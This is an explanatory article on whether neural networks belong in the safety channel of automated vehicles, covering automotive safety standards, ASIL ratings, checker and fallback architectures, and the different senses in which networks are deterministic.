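# Neural networks in the safety channel of automated vehicles, and why deterministic safety standards resist them

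## Background: driving software, neural networks and safety levels

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose computer does some or all of the driving. Its driving software now relies heavily on neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples. Many designs add a separate safety channel, which checks the driving software and can brake or stop the car. Engineers disagree about whether the safety channel may also use neural networks, largely because the car industry wrote its safety standards with hand-written software in mind.

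### From sensor data to a trajectory

Classical driving software is a chain of modules, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes in their usual order. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply raw data, and a localisation step works out where the car is on its map. Perception turns the data into a list of surrounding objects with their positions and speeds, and marks the area where the car can drive. Prediction estimates each object's path over the next several seconds. Planning then chooses a trajectory (a path with its timing), and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

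When a car with modular driving software does something wrong, an engineer can check each module's output and find the one that failed. But information is lost at every interface between modules. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, gives the example of an object detector that passes on only a box and a label and drops the rest of the scene, some of which the planner could have used. Errors also pass from one module to the next, so a misread traffic light leads to a wrong plan and possibly a collision.

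An end-to-end network removes the hand-made interfaces and turns sensor data directly into a trajectory or, in some designs, steering and acceleration commands. Kapse describes an early example, ALVINN, a 1989 system in which a network with 29 units in its middle layer turned a 30-by-32 camera image and a coarse laser range image into a steering direction. The scale of these systems grew in the 2020s. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code in 2024 with a single network that ran from the cameras to the controls.

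Modular and end-to-end systems overlap. Modular systems also contain neural networks, above all in perception, and most current end-to-end systems have plenty of internal structure. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) count a system as end-to-end when its developers optimise the whole mapping for the final driving output, whatever stages lie in between. UniAD, which they survey, still detects and tracks objects, maps the road and predicts motion, but it is trained so that these tasks serve planning. For safety, where the trained parts sit and what they output therefore matter more than whether the system is called modular or end-to-end. A trajectory is a convenient output because another component can check it before the car acts on it.

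### Training and freezing a network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. Training usually begins with random weights, which produce useless output. The training program feeds in a recorded scene, compares the network's output with what a human driver did, calculates which way to change each weight to shrink the difference, and adjusts all the weights slightly. It repeats this over a very large number of scenes. Engineers call this imitation learning. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common second phase, reinforcement learning, in which the network also drives through rare or dangerous simulated situations and a reward formula favours larger safety margins and smoother driving. The developers then compress the result and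 install it in the fleet. A network is called frozen if its weights no longer change once it is in the car. Any improvement to a frozen network arrives as a new version that the manufacturer trained elsewhere.

Freezing a network fixes its arithmetic, but developers still don't know what it will output for a scene unlike any in the training data. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) attributes this to developers specifying the network through data. The specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of camera image and laser scan. Between the examples, safety depends on the network interpolating sensibly, and sometimes it does not. One classifier in the report told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. Training also favours common cases over rare ones, so error rates rise in conditions that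 the data covered thinly. The National Academies conclude that learned perception will never be perfect and that designers have to plan around its errors.

### Who takes over

Up to a certain level of automation, the driver plans around those errors. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). The levels specify who does each job rather than how well the car drives. They set out who steers and controls speed, who watches the road, and who performs the fallback when the system fails or reaches the edge of its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for).

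At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises and immediately corrects it when needed. At Level 3 the system does the whole driving task within its domain. The person need not watch but must take over on request, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. At Level 4 nobody has to respond, so the system itself must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The action that gets it there is called a minimal risk manoeuvre. In one of the taxonomy's examples, a driverless car has a system failure, turns on its hazard flashers, steers to the shoulder, parks and calls for help. Level 3 does not guarantee this ability, though some Level 3 cars can do it under certain conditions, such as when the shoulder is clear.

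Without a supervising driver, the software must handle errors that the driver would have corrected. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper illustrates the change with a lane-keeping system that a driver supervises. If the system wrenches the steering wheel violently, the driver can't hold it even with both hands, so engineers add a limiter that caps the steering force. The limiter can be simple and extremely reliable because it needs no information about where the lane is. If the system merely drifts out of the lane, the limiter does nothing, but an attentive driver steers back, so one drift per thousand hours might be acceptable.

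At Level 3 no attentive driver is there to correct the drift, so the drift itself has to become very rare. Safety then depends on the components that detect the lane and the obstacles in it, which are the ones most likely to contain neural networks. The takeover request does little in the worst cases. At 60 km/h a car covers 30 metres in 1.8 seconds, too little time for a person who was reading to look up and understand the scene, and a system that has failed to detect a pedestrian will not request a takeover to avoid that pedestrian. Deciding whether the car has left its operational design domain also depends on fallible sensing. The National Academies warn that if the component that checks for fog or darkness uses machine learning, it will make errors of its own.

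### Three kinds of failure, two standards

If an automated car brakes hard on an empty road, a passenger cannot tell why. Werling and colleagues list several possible causes that require quite different remedies.

A random hardware fault, such as a flipped bit in the computer's memory, can make a stored distance far too small. Nobody can predict when such a fault will occur, but engineers can estimate how often parts fail and add checks or backup parts accordingly.

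Or the program may have tried to read from an empty memory address because a programmer overlooked a case. Such a bug is a systematic fault. It is in the design or specification from the start, affects every car with that software, and recurs whenever the same conditions do. A spare computer running the same code has the same bug, so someone has to find the mistake and remove it.

The network may also classify a harmless object as an obstacle even though the hardware works and the code runs as intended. This is a functional insufficiency, a limit of performance or specification that causes danger when nothing has broken.

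ISO 26262, the industry's functional safety standard, covers random hardware faults and systematic faults. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies and misuse that the maker could have foreseen, a subject the industry calls the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) divides the scope of the two standards in the same way.

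Engineers who apply ISO 26262 start from a description of what the vehicle is meant to do and look for ways it could depart from that description. Werling and colleagues use potholes to show the limits of this approach. If the description contains no requirement to slow down for bad road surfaces, then hitting a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction, and the analysis will never produce a safety requirement about potholes. Under ISO 21448, engineers also have to ask whether the intended behaviour is itself safe.

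The standards also differ in how they treat remaining errors. Under ISO 26262, developers are supposed to resolve every error they identify. But no perception system will meet every time a requirement such as detecting any pedestrian within 50 metres and placing them with a lengthwise error of at most one metre. Sufficiently long testing will always turn up violations. ISO 21448 allows for such violations. Developers set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, for example that the system must cause fewer injuries than human drivers do. They then gather evidence that the car meets the criterion and continue monitoring after release.

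Trained networks don't fit neatly on either side of this boundary. A frozen network repeats a misclassification whenever it gets exactly the same input, much as a bug recurs, but there is no faulty line of code to correct. Werling and colleagues object to the division for Level 3 and above. They point out that engineers outside the car industry treat a sensor's insufficiency as part of functional safety, and they argue against writing two safety concepts for software that has both kinds of problem. A newer specification, ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both standards to machine learning.

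### From a hazard to an ASIL

The rigour that ISO 26262 requires depends on the hazard. Early in development, engineers pair driving scenes with wrong vehicle behaviours and rate each pair on three scales, summarised by Abbaspour and colleagues. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain). Exposure runs from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability) and measures how often the car is in a situation where the wrong behaviour would hurt someone, regardless of how often that behaviour occurs. Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control) and depends only on the reactions of the driver and other road users.

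A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). Combinations below A receive the label QM, for quality management, which means that the function needs no ASIL. For the gravest injuries, S3, the entries are:

| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
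| E4 | B | C | D |

The entries for S1 and S2 follow the same pattern, so the sum of the three class numbers determines the level for any combination of S1 to S3, E1 to E4 and C1 to C3. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives ASIL C, 8 gives ASIL B, 7 gives ASIL A, and anything lower gives QM.

Werling and colleagues work through a traffic-jam example with illustrative numbers. A vehicle has stopped partly inside the lane, and the car in front steers around it. If the automated car stays in the centre of the lane, it hits the stopped vehicle. Such a crash can kill, so severity is S3. The stopped vehicle cannot move and no driver is watching, so controllability is C3. In fleet data, the scene occurs about once in every 50 operating hours, which they rate as E2. The three numbers add up to 8, which makes avoiding this collision a safety requirement at ASIL B.

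If the same scene turns up on nearly every drive, exposure is E4, the sum is 10, and the requirement moves to ASIL D. The developers then have to meet the most demanding set of methods in the standard, even though the crash is no worse and the sensors are the same. Controllability matters just as much. With S3 and E4, a hazard that the driver can easily control (C1) gets ASIL B, while the same hazard with nobody to control it (C3) gets ASIL D. For this reason, Abbaspour and colleagues expect rising automation to increase the ASIL of some systems.

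Werling and colleagues also calculate how often the car could afford to miss the stopped vehicle, using

$$\lambda_i = \lambda_s \cdot p_b \cdot p_c \cdot p_i$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the rate of fatal injuries from this scene, $\lambda_s$ the rate of the scene itself (0.02 per hour), $p_b$ the probability that the car fails to react, $p_c$ the probability that a collision follows (1.0) and $p_i$ the probability that the collision is fatal (0.1). A car that never reacted would cause 0.002 fatal injuries per hour. If the designers allow this scene a budget of one fatal injury per billion hours, $p_b$ can be at most $5 \times 10^{-7}$, or one miss in two million encounters. Were the scene to arise once an hour, the same budget would permit one miss in a hundred million.

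The ASIL uses none of this arithmetic. For software, the letter from the table determines which development methods to use but doesn't set a failure rate. Werling and colleagues explain that the field has no broadly accepted way to demonstrate software reliability statistically, so the standards rely on processes that worked in earlier projects. They set numerical limits only for random hardware faults.

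A QM rating is weak evidence that a component is harmless. Abbaspour and colleagues examine a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. A perception component, commonly a neural network, judges whether the road is suitable, and if it wrongly accepts a road, the feature switches on where it should not. In their ISO 26262 analysis, they rated this event QM because the driver remains responsible. In their ISO 21448 analysis, they rated the same event a hazard with severity S2 and controllability C2, because someone could be severely injured even if nothing in the car had broken. ISO 21448 then requires an estimate of the remaining risk. For their example, they assume that this estimate exceeds the acceptance criterion, and they add a requirement for diverse sensing to confirm that the car is inside its operational design domain.

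## How a main channel and a safety channel share control

When no human supervises the driving, another part of the system has to detect a bad plan and respond to it. Most published designs divide this work among three components. The checker checks whether the main channel's proposed trajectory is safe. The fallback drives a minimal risk manoeuvre when the checker rejects that trajectory or the main channel stops sending one. The arbiter selects which channel's commands reach the brakes and steering. A safety channel can contain a checker, a fallback or both.

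Rejecting a trajectory and stopping the car are separate tasks, and the safety channel can fail at either. For example, a checker may correctly reject a trajectory but hand control to a fallback that can no longer locate the lane.

How much a checker can catch depends on the world model it uses, the current description of the road, the objects on it and their likely movements. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) surveys the published designs. In the simplest one, the checker tests the trajectory against the main channel's own world model. If the main channel has missed a pedestrian, neither the planner nor the checker accounts for that pedestrian, and the trajectory passes. A checker with a separate world model can catch the omission if it does not miss the pedestrian too.

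### Spare copies and watchdogs

*Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposes pairing the main channel with a simpler one that only has to recognise critical errors in the main channel and bring the car to a safe stop within a limited time. The paper explains that a second copy of the main channel would keep the car driving when one computer fails, but engineers would still have to show that the software is safe, and a shared flaw could disable both copies at once. If the two channels ran different software, they would sometimes disagree, and the system would need a way to decide between them.

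A hardware watchdog is an even simpler mechanism, a timer that raises an alarm or restarts a computer when an expected signal fails to arrive. In *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving*, Fu, Groote and colleagues (2020) use watchdogs and regular "heartbeat" messages to catch crashed applications, frozen operating systems and stuck schedulers. They compare the main channel with a safety channel to catch a missed object or a path that leads to a collision. A watchdog would not detect these errors, because a network that misses a pedestrian still delivers its output on time.

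Such errors cause most disengagements, the moments when a supervised test car drops out of automated driving. Hanselaar and colleagues cite an analysis that attributed 69% of disengagements to functional insufficiencies and 14% to faults.

### One control cycle

The computer engineer Hermann Kopetz proposed an architecture that shows the full exchange between the channels. TrustMotion's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4*, a company paper by Wilfried Steiner of TTTech Labs, describes its main steps, and Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, add the details. One cycle runs as follows:

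1. The main channel computes a trajectory with matching steering, drive and brake commands. It sends them to the checker and to the arbiter, which consists of two identical units so that the car can tolerate the loss of one.
2. The fallback runs all the time, and in each cycle it sends a trajectory for a minimal risk manoeuvre to the same recipients.
3. The checker tests both trajectories against its own world model. The arbiter also returns a copy of what it received, and the checker compares the copies. Without this comparison, a faulty computer could send a harmless trajectory to the checker and a dangerous one to the arbiter.
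4. The checker sends its verdicts to the arbiter. If it has accepted the main channel's trajectory, the arbiter forwards the main channel's commands and the next cycle begins.
5. If the checker has rejected the main channel's trajectory and accepted the fallback's, the arbiter forwards the fallback's commands, and the fallback drives until the car has stopped.
6. If the checker has rejected both or has gone silent, the car performs a stored stop, a simple braking manoeuvre that the system keeps ready in advance. Engineers call it a pre-buffered minimal risk manoeuvre.

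The fallback's manoeuvre in step 5 takes much longer than one cycle. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (Lodder, van der Ploeg and colleagues, 2023) simulates a car in a string of automated vehicles that has a severe fault, such as a power steering failure, and must park on the road shoulder. If the shoulder is long enough, the car leaves its lane before braking. Otherwise it starts braking in its lane. At the controller's braking limit of 3.5 m/s², the car needs more than nine seconds and about 156 metres to stop from 33 m/s (about 119 km/h), the top speed in the model.

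During those seconds the fallback has to follow the road and avoid other traffic. Lodder and colleagues assumed a straight road and left collision avoidance for later work. Fu and colleagues include a much simpler emergency channel that uses no sensors and only stops the car. But Törngren and colleagues warn that stopping can be dangerous, for instance in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel. A fallback that only brakes can work without perception, and therefore without neural networks, but one that pulls over has to detect where the shoulder is and whether anything is on it.

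Designers must also decide which conditions justify a takeover. Törngren and colleagues use two sets. Internal conditions are signs of a problem in the main channel, such as an error flag or a gap between the path it planned and the path the car follows. External conditions concern the traffic. The safety channel estimates the risk over the next few seconds and identifies a hazard when the estimate exceeds a threshold. If another driver caused the hazard, the main channel should respond with its own safety manoeuvre, and the safety channel takes over only if it doesn't.

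They left open whether the safety channel could also make up for the main channel's perception errors. Simpler, more cautious perception might detect an object that the main channel missed, but it would also produce false alarms.

### Wrong verdicts in four architectures

An error in judging a trajectory can let a dangerous one through (a wrong acceptance) or take control from a main channel that was driving safely (a wrong rejection). The consequences of either error depend on how the designers connect the components.

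In 2023 the Safety & Architecture working group of The Autonomous, an industry and research community that TTTech Auto started in 2019, published a report on the main architectures. According to Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024), a preview of a conference talk on that work, the group judged that the most suitable architectures combine a doer (the main channel), a checker and a fallback. These architectures keep the car controllable after a failure and make it easier to divide a safety requirement between independent elements. Drago and colleagues modelled four of the group's reference architectures for a Level 4 car on a motorway.

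Triple modular redundancy uses voting instead of a checker. Three complete driving channels with different software send their outputs to two identical voters. Different programs rarely plan exactly the same trajectory, so the voters count similar ones as agreeing and forward a trajectory that has a majority. If two channels have stopped sending outputs, the voters forward whatever the remaining one sends.

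In Kopetz's architecture, called channel-wise doer/checker/fallback, a single checker evaluates both the main channel and the fallback. If either fails, the other stops the car.

In the layer-wise doer/checker/fallback architecture, the main channel and the fallback each have a checker. The car continues its journey as long as the main channel and its checker work, even if the fallback has failed.

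AD-EYE is named after a simulation platform at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, which its developers used to test the architecture of Törngren and colleagues. The checker continuously updates the limits within which the main channel may operate, which Drago and colleagues call a permissive envelope. When the main channel breaks a limit, the arbiter hands control to the fallback, which uses simplified perception and follows paths validated in advance.

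| Architecture | After a wrong acceptance | After a wrong rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Triple redundancy with voting | Two faulty channels outvote the healthy one, or a faulty channel is the only one still sending. The car follows a dangerous trajectory. | Three safe but dissimilar trajectories give no majority. The car performs the stored stop. |
| Channel-wise doer/checker/fallback | The car follows the dangerous trajectory of whichever channel is driving. | The fallback stops the car. If the checker rejects the fallback too, the car performs the stored stop. |
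| Layer-wise doer/checker/fallback | The car follows the dangerous trajectory of whichever layer is driving. | If the main channel's checker errs, the fallback stops the car. If the fallback's checker errs, the car drives on without a usable fallback. |
| AD-EYE | The envelope is too wide, and the car follows the main channel's dangerous trajectory. | The envelope is too narrow, and the fallback takes over. No component checks the fallback's trajectory. |

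In all four architectures, a wrongly accepted trajectory reaches the brakes and steering without a further check. A wrong acceptance does harm only if the channel in control is also planning something dangerous, whereas a wrong rejection disrupts a drive that was going well. In AD-EYE, that disruption can itself be dangerous, because control passes from a working main channel to an unchecked fallback. Even when the fallback works, Hanselaar and colleagues count a wrong rejection as a loss of safety as well as comfort, because simple fallbacks tend to brake hard.

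Early tests of AD-EYE could not measure how often its checker errs, because the simulator gave the safety channel the true position of every object, whereas a real checker would have to detect the objects itself. Mohan and Törngren (2019, *AD-EYE*) ran the main channel on simulated sensor data with realistic obstructions and weather. The safety channel could use the true positions to disable the main channel and trigger a safe stop.

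### Simple and complex components

The architectures depend on a distinction between simple and complex components, which also appears in a patent by Helpa, Kopetz and colleagues (2019), *Fault-tolerant method and device for controlling an autonomous technical system*. Their design runs the simple software on fault-tolerant hardware and provides the complex software in several different versions. The fault-tolerant hardware protects against random hardware faults, which is sufficient if the software is simple enough to be free of bugs. For complex software, the design relies on the versions having different flaws.

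Drago and colleagues classify components as simple or complex by how well engineers can verify them. A simple component behaves deterministically, and engineers can verify it fully, preferably with mathematical proof. Engineers have to assume that a complex component may fail in any way, including by sending contradictory messages to different recipients.

Drago and colleagues model only the voters and arbiters as simple components. They assume that these fail only by ceasing to produce output, and never for a reason they share with another component. The main channels, fallbacks and checkers are all complex. A failed checker may stop producing output, accept faulty output or reject correct output.

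A neural network could serve as the checker without breaking the model's assumptions, because the model requires only the arbiter to be deterministic. Törngren and colleagues, however, want the whole safety channel to be deterministic and transparent, and they prefer algorithms built from physical models because engineers can follow the reasoning. Both approaches need a simple, verifiable core, but only Törngren and colleagues include the checker in it.

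Formal proofs have so far focused on that core. TrustMotion reports that an exhaustive computer search through the failure scenarios found Kopetz's architecture safe. The search treats the main channel, checker and fallback as units that can send any sequence of messages, without examining how each one works. Fu and colleagues proved that the logic that switches their system between degraded modes meets five safety requirements. Such proofs can show that the arbiter responds correctly to a checker's verdict, but not that the verdict is right.

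### A stochastic comparison

Drago and colleagues represented each architecture as a stochastic activity network, a model in which components fail at random times and the combination of failures determines the state of the whole car. The car is either working, stopped safely or in an unsafe state such as a loss of control. The model includes no repairs, so a car that leaves the working state never returns to it.

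The study assumes constant failure rates of $10^{-5}$ per hour for each complex component and $10^{-6}$ per hour for each simple one. A complex component therefore has roughly a 30% chance of failing within 35,000 hours, the longest finite period in the study and about twelve years of driving at eight hours a day. TrustMotion suggests that a whole Level 4 system should fail no more than about once in $10^8$ hours, so a single complex component would fail a thousand times too often.

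The baseline also assumes that 87.5% of failures in complex components are independent and that the other 12.5% affect several components together. It assumes that a failed complex component produces wrong outputs in 30% of cases and no output in the rest, and that the stored stop succeeds 85% of the time. For the voting architecture, Drago and colleagues also varied how often healthy channels disagree, from once in a million hours to once in ten thousand hours.

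Layer-wise doer/checker/fallback had the lowest probability of an unsafe outcome over the 35,000 hours. The channel-wise version came second, though early on it was less safe than voting with rare disagreements. AD-EYE followed. Voting with frequent disagreements came last because whenever it failed to find a majority, the vehicle made a stored stop, which could itself go wrong.

The architectures ranked differently on how long the car stayed in service. Voting did best when disagreements were rare or moderately frequent, followed by the layer-wise architecture. AD-EYE and especially the channel-wise architecture ended the journey sooner because they stop the car at the first failure.

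Drago and colleagues also asked how each car would end up if it ran until it left service. AD-EYE was the most likely to finish in a safe stop, narrowly ahead of the channel-wise architecture. The layer-wise architecture did worse because it keeps driving with failed parts, which gives further failures time to prevent a safe stop. This result depends heavily on assuming no repairs. An operator who replaced a failed fallback within days would remove most of the time spent driving with failed parts, so the ranking over a limited period is probably the better guide.

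#### Sensitivity to common-cause failure

Drago and colleagues varied the share of failures that affect several components at once from 5% to an upper limit, which the paper gives as 15% in one place and 20% in another. A higher share lengthened the average time in service. Each component's total failure rate stayed the same, so more shared failures meant fewer independent ones, and independent failures are usually what end the journey first. The ranking by time in service and the balance between safe and unsafe endings did not change.

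This seems to conflict with the usual emphasis on independence, which Fraunhofer calls a key challenge in implementing these architectures, but the model covers only one kind of shared failure, in which a common cause breaks several components at a random moment and they stay broken. The model contains no traffic scenes, so it leaves out cases where two networks work as designed but might both miss the same oddly dressed pedestrian and then detect the next one correctly. Drago and colleagues do not estimate how often a main channel and its checker would err together in this way, so their result is little help in judging the risk of using similar networks in both.

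Other settings mattered more. When failed components produced wrong outputs more often, the layer-wise architecture ended in an unsafe state noticeably more often, while AD-EYE and the channel-wise version hardly changed. Because those two stop at the first sign of trouble, they were more sensitive to the success rate of the stored stop, which Drago and colleagues varied from 75% to 95%.

The rates are preliminary estimates agreed with the working group. Drago and colleagues gave every complex component the same rate because they found no established data to justify different ones, and they have not compared the results with real vehicles. Two of the five authors work at TTTech Auto, which analyses safety architectures for clients. The study is useful for comparing how the architectures respond to the same failures, but it is not evidence that any checker, learned or hand-written, would fail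 as rarely as once in 100,000 hours.

### Intervening at the last safe moment

A checker that reacts to every predicted danger will interrupt many drives that would have turned out fine, since the main channel often corrects its own plan a moment later. Hanselaar and colleagues designed the Safety Shell to use this time. It combines two or more channels, each able to continue the journey by itself. The arbiter tests every channel's trajectory against every channel's world model and calculates the risk at each future moment:

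$$R_{ij}(\tau) = \sum_{E} P_{E,ij}(\tau)\, S_{E,ij}(\tau)$$

Here $R_{ij}(\tau)$ is the risk of channel $j$'s trajectory at future time $\tau$ according to channel $i$'s world model. $P$ is the probability of a harmful event $E$, such as a collision, and $S$ is its severity.

If the risk exceeds a threshold in any world model, the arbiter determines how long it can wait before intervening. It calculates the risk of following the planned trajectory until time $\theta$ and then making an emergency stop. The last safe intervention time is the latest $\theta$ that keeps this risk below the threshold in every world model.

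A car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. If a stationary obstacle is 65 metres away, the car can travel 40 metres before it has to brake fully, so the last safe intervention time is 2 seconds. Unless the car's plan changes, the time left decreases by one second every second.

The arbiter does not always wait for the last moment. Switching to another channel earlier allows gentler braking, and Hanselaar and colleagues estimate how much earlier with

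$$\tau_C = \frac{v}{2}\left(\frac{1}{a_i} - \frac{1}{a_L}\right)$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $a_i$ the braking that passengers should feel when channel $i$ takes over and $a_L$ the braking in an emergency. At 20 m/s, a comfortable 3.5 m/s² requires a stopping distance of 57 metres instead of 25, and the car covers the extra 32 metres in about 1.6 seconds. The other channel must therefore take over that long before the last safe moment. Designers can set this consideration time lower for a channel that often raises false alarms, so that the preferred channel has longer to correct itself.

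In the simulations, the arbiter treated a trajectory as safe enough if at least 1.9 seconds remained. Below that, it switched to another safe channel once the remaining time fell to that channel's consideration time. If no safe channel was available and only 0.4 seconds remained, it triggered the emergency stop.

In one test, a pedestrian is about to cross the road, but the preferred channel places them far from the lane. The second channel locates them correctly, and in its world model the preferred channel's trajectory leads to a collision. The arbiter waits at first because the last safe intervention time, 1.6 seconds, is still longer than the second channel's consideration time of 1.5 seconds. A tenth of a second later the two times are equal and the preferred channel still has the pedestrian in the wrong place, so the arbiter switches to the second channel, which continues the journey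 safely.

#### What the simulations found

Hanselaar and colleagues compared the Safety Shell with four alternatives in ten kinds of test at 29 to 90 km/h. They deliberately introduced errors such as missed objects, wrong positions and dangerous plans. For missed objects, the results were:

| Design | Collisions, error in first channel only | Journeys completed | Collisions, same error in first two channels | Journeys completed |
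|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel, no checker | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Separate checker and fallback | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Planner restricted to space that both world models show as free | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Two extra world models that enforce safe distances | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

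When only one channel had the error, every form of checking prevented all the collisions, and the designs differed only in whether the car reached its destination. When both channels missed the same object, every two-channel design, including the Safety Shell, crashed every time, because better timing cannot help if no world model contains the object.

The three-channel designs avoided these crashes because Hanselaar and colleagues left the third channel free of the error. The simulation therefore can't show whether a real third channel would detect what the other two had missed, which a designer needs to know.

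The Safety Shell's clearest advantage was in handling false alarms. When the second channel falsely reported a pedestrian in the car's lane, the design with a separate checker and fallback braked at 8 m/s² and never finished the journey. The Safety Shell always finished and braked at 0.2 m/s² on average, because its channels could plan a way around the supposed pedestrian. The design that restricts the planner to space both world models show as free did almost as well, braking at 0.6 m/s².

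These results come from simple simulated roads. Unless a test introduced an error, every world model accurately predicted the movement of the objects it had detected for the next three seconds. Hanselaar and colleagues admit that this probably makes the simplified safety channels look better than they are. The risk threshold was based on the experimenter's own sense of what was unreasonable. In crowded places, the channels might reject so many of each other's trajectories that the car could not move, a problem the researchers left for future work.

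The Safety Shell also needs a more complicated arbiter. Drago and colleagues could treat voters and arbiters as simple because these only compare outputs or follow a checker's verdict. The Safety Shell's arbiter has to estimate collision probabilities and severities for every pairing of a trajectory with a world model, and recalculate them for many possible braking times, so verifying it fully would be considerably harder. The Safety Shell's benefit also depends on how differently its channels fail, and Hanselaar and colleagues know of no method for measuring that.

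## Four meanings of "deterministic"

Törngren and colleagues want the whole safety channel to be deterministic, and engineers often object to neural networks on the ground that they are not. Whether the objection is right depends on which of four properties the word refers to:

1. **Repeatable function:** the same input always gives the same output.
2. **Bit-identical results:** real computers reproduce that output down to the last binary digit.
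3. **Bounded time:** the computation always finishes within a known limit.
4. **Predictable behaviour:** engineers can work out from the design what the component will do, even for inputs that nobody has tested.

A frozen network has the first property. Careful engineering can give it the second and, on suitable hardware, much of the third. It largely lacks the fourth, which is the subject of most of the dispute about safety channels.

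### The same output for the same input

A frozen network's arithmetic has no random step unless the developers add one, so each input has exactly one output. *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues, 2020), a paper about aircraft, calls such networks deterministic in this sense.

The input has to include everything the calculation uses. Some driving networks combine the current camera images with information from earlier frames, so an engineer who replays a frame without that information may get a different result.

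Repeatability is more useful during development than on the road. It lets engineers reproduce a failure from a recording and check whether a new version corrects it. But a moving car almost never receives the same image twice, because the light, the viewpoint and the sensor noise always differ a little, so a correct answer for one image does not guarantee a correct answer for the next.

### The same bits on real hardware

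Computers usually store fractions in floating-point format, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. The rounding makes the order of additions matter, as an example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) demonstrates:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0$$

$$0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first line, the computer has to store the sum of 0.1 and $10^{20}$, which takes 22 digits. The common 64-bit format holds about 16, so the 0.1 is lost before the subtraction. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, and the 0.1 remains.

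A unit in a neural network may add up thousands of products. An ordinary processor can add them one after another, but a graphics processor (GPU) splits the sum among thousands of small arithmetic units. It then combines the partial results in a pattern that depends on the hardware, as *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) lists several choices that change how the products are grouped, including the size of the blocks the program divides the calculation into and the number of pieces it splits a long sum into. Some programs also add partial results in whatever order they arrive, which can change the total from one run to the next.

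Without that last technique, a given program on a given chip normally produces exactly the same output every time it runs on the same input. Differences appear when engineers change the chip or the program. Successive generations of NVIDIA GPUs even round differently inside their matrix units, so the same instructions can produce results that differ in their last digits.

Rebuilding the software can have the same effect. TensorRT, NVIDIA's tool for preparing a trained network for its chips, times several ways of computing each layer and keeps the fastest. When two are about equally fast, random variation in the timing can determine which one is kept. NVIDIA's *Precision Control* therefore warns that repeated builds of the same network will typically not give bit-identical results. NVIDIA's *Algorithm Selection and Reproducible Builds* describes how to avoid this by saving a record of the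 choices and supplying it to the next build. A manufacturer can also install the exact file it tested.

#### How large the differences are

Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, measured the effect on Raspberry Pi computers by running a small image classifier on 1,000 pictures and changing only the software library that performed the arithmetic. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, all 1,000 outputs changed, but none of the predicted labels did. On average, about 8 of the 23 binary digits stored after the leading 1 no longer matched.

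They then converted the network to 8-bit integers, a step called quantisation. All the outputs became identical across both libraries and three processor designs. Two larger networks also gave identical results on 500 pictures each, although the two processors used different instructions. Integer addition is exact as long as the total fits in the available space, so the order of addition no longer matters. They identify one exception, an instruction on some PC processors that caps intermediate sums at 16 bits, which makes the order matter again once a sum reaches the cap.

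Developers who want to keep floating-point numbers can fix the order of operations instead. *Verde* (2025) describes RepOps, a library that does this for common neural network operations on different kinds of hardware.

Differences this small rarely matter for driving, but they can change a decision when a score lies almost exactly on a threshold. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra cite earlier experiments in which researchers constructed pictures that received different labels on different processors.

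Bit-identical results also help detect hardware faults. If two computers run the same network on the same images and should produce exactly the same output, any difference reveals a fault. If rounding can make the outputs differ even when both computers are working correctly, the designer has to allow a tolerance, and a fault that changes the output by less than that tolerance can go undetected.

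### An upper bound on computing time

A network can always give the same output for the same input and still give it too late. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports an experiment with a computer for medical devices. The outputs showed no deviation over 30,000 runs, but the average computing time rose from 14.5 to 73.7 milliseconds as other programs took up to 75% of the processor.

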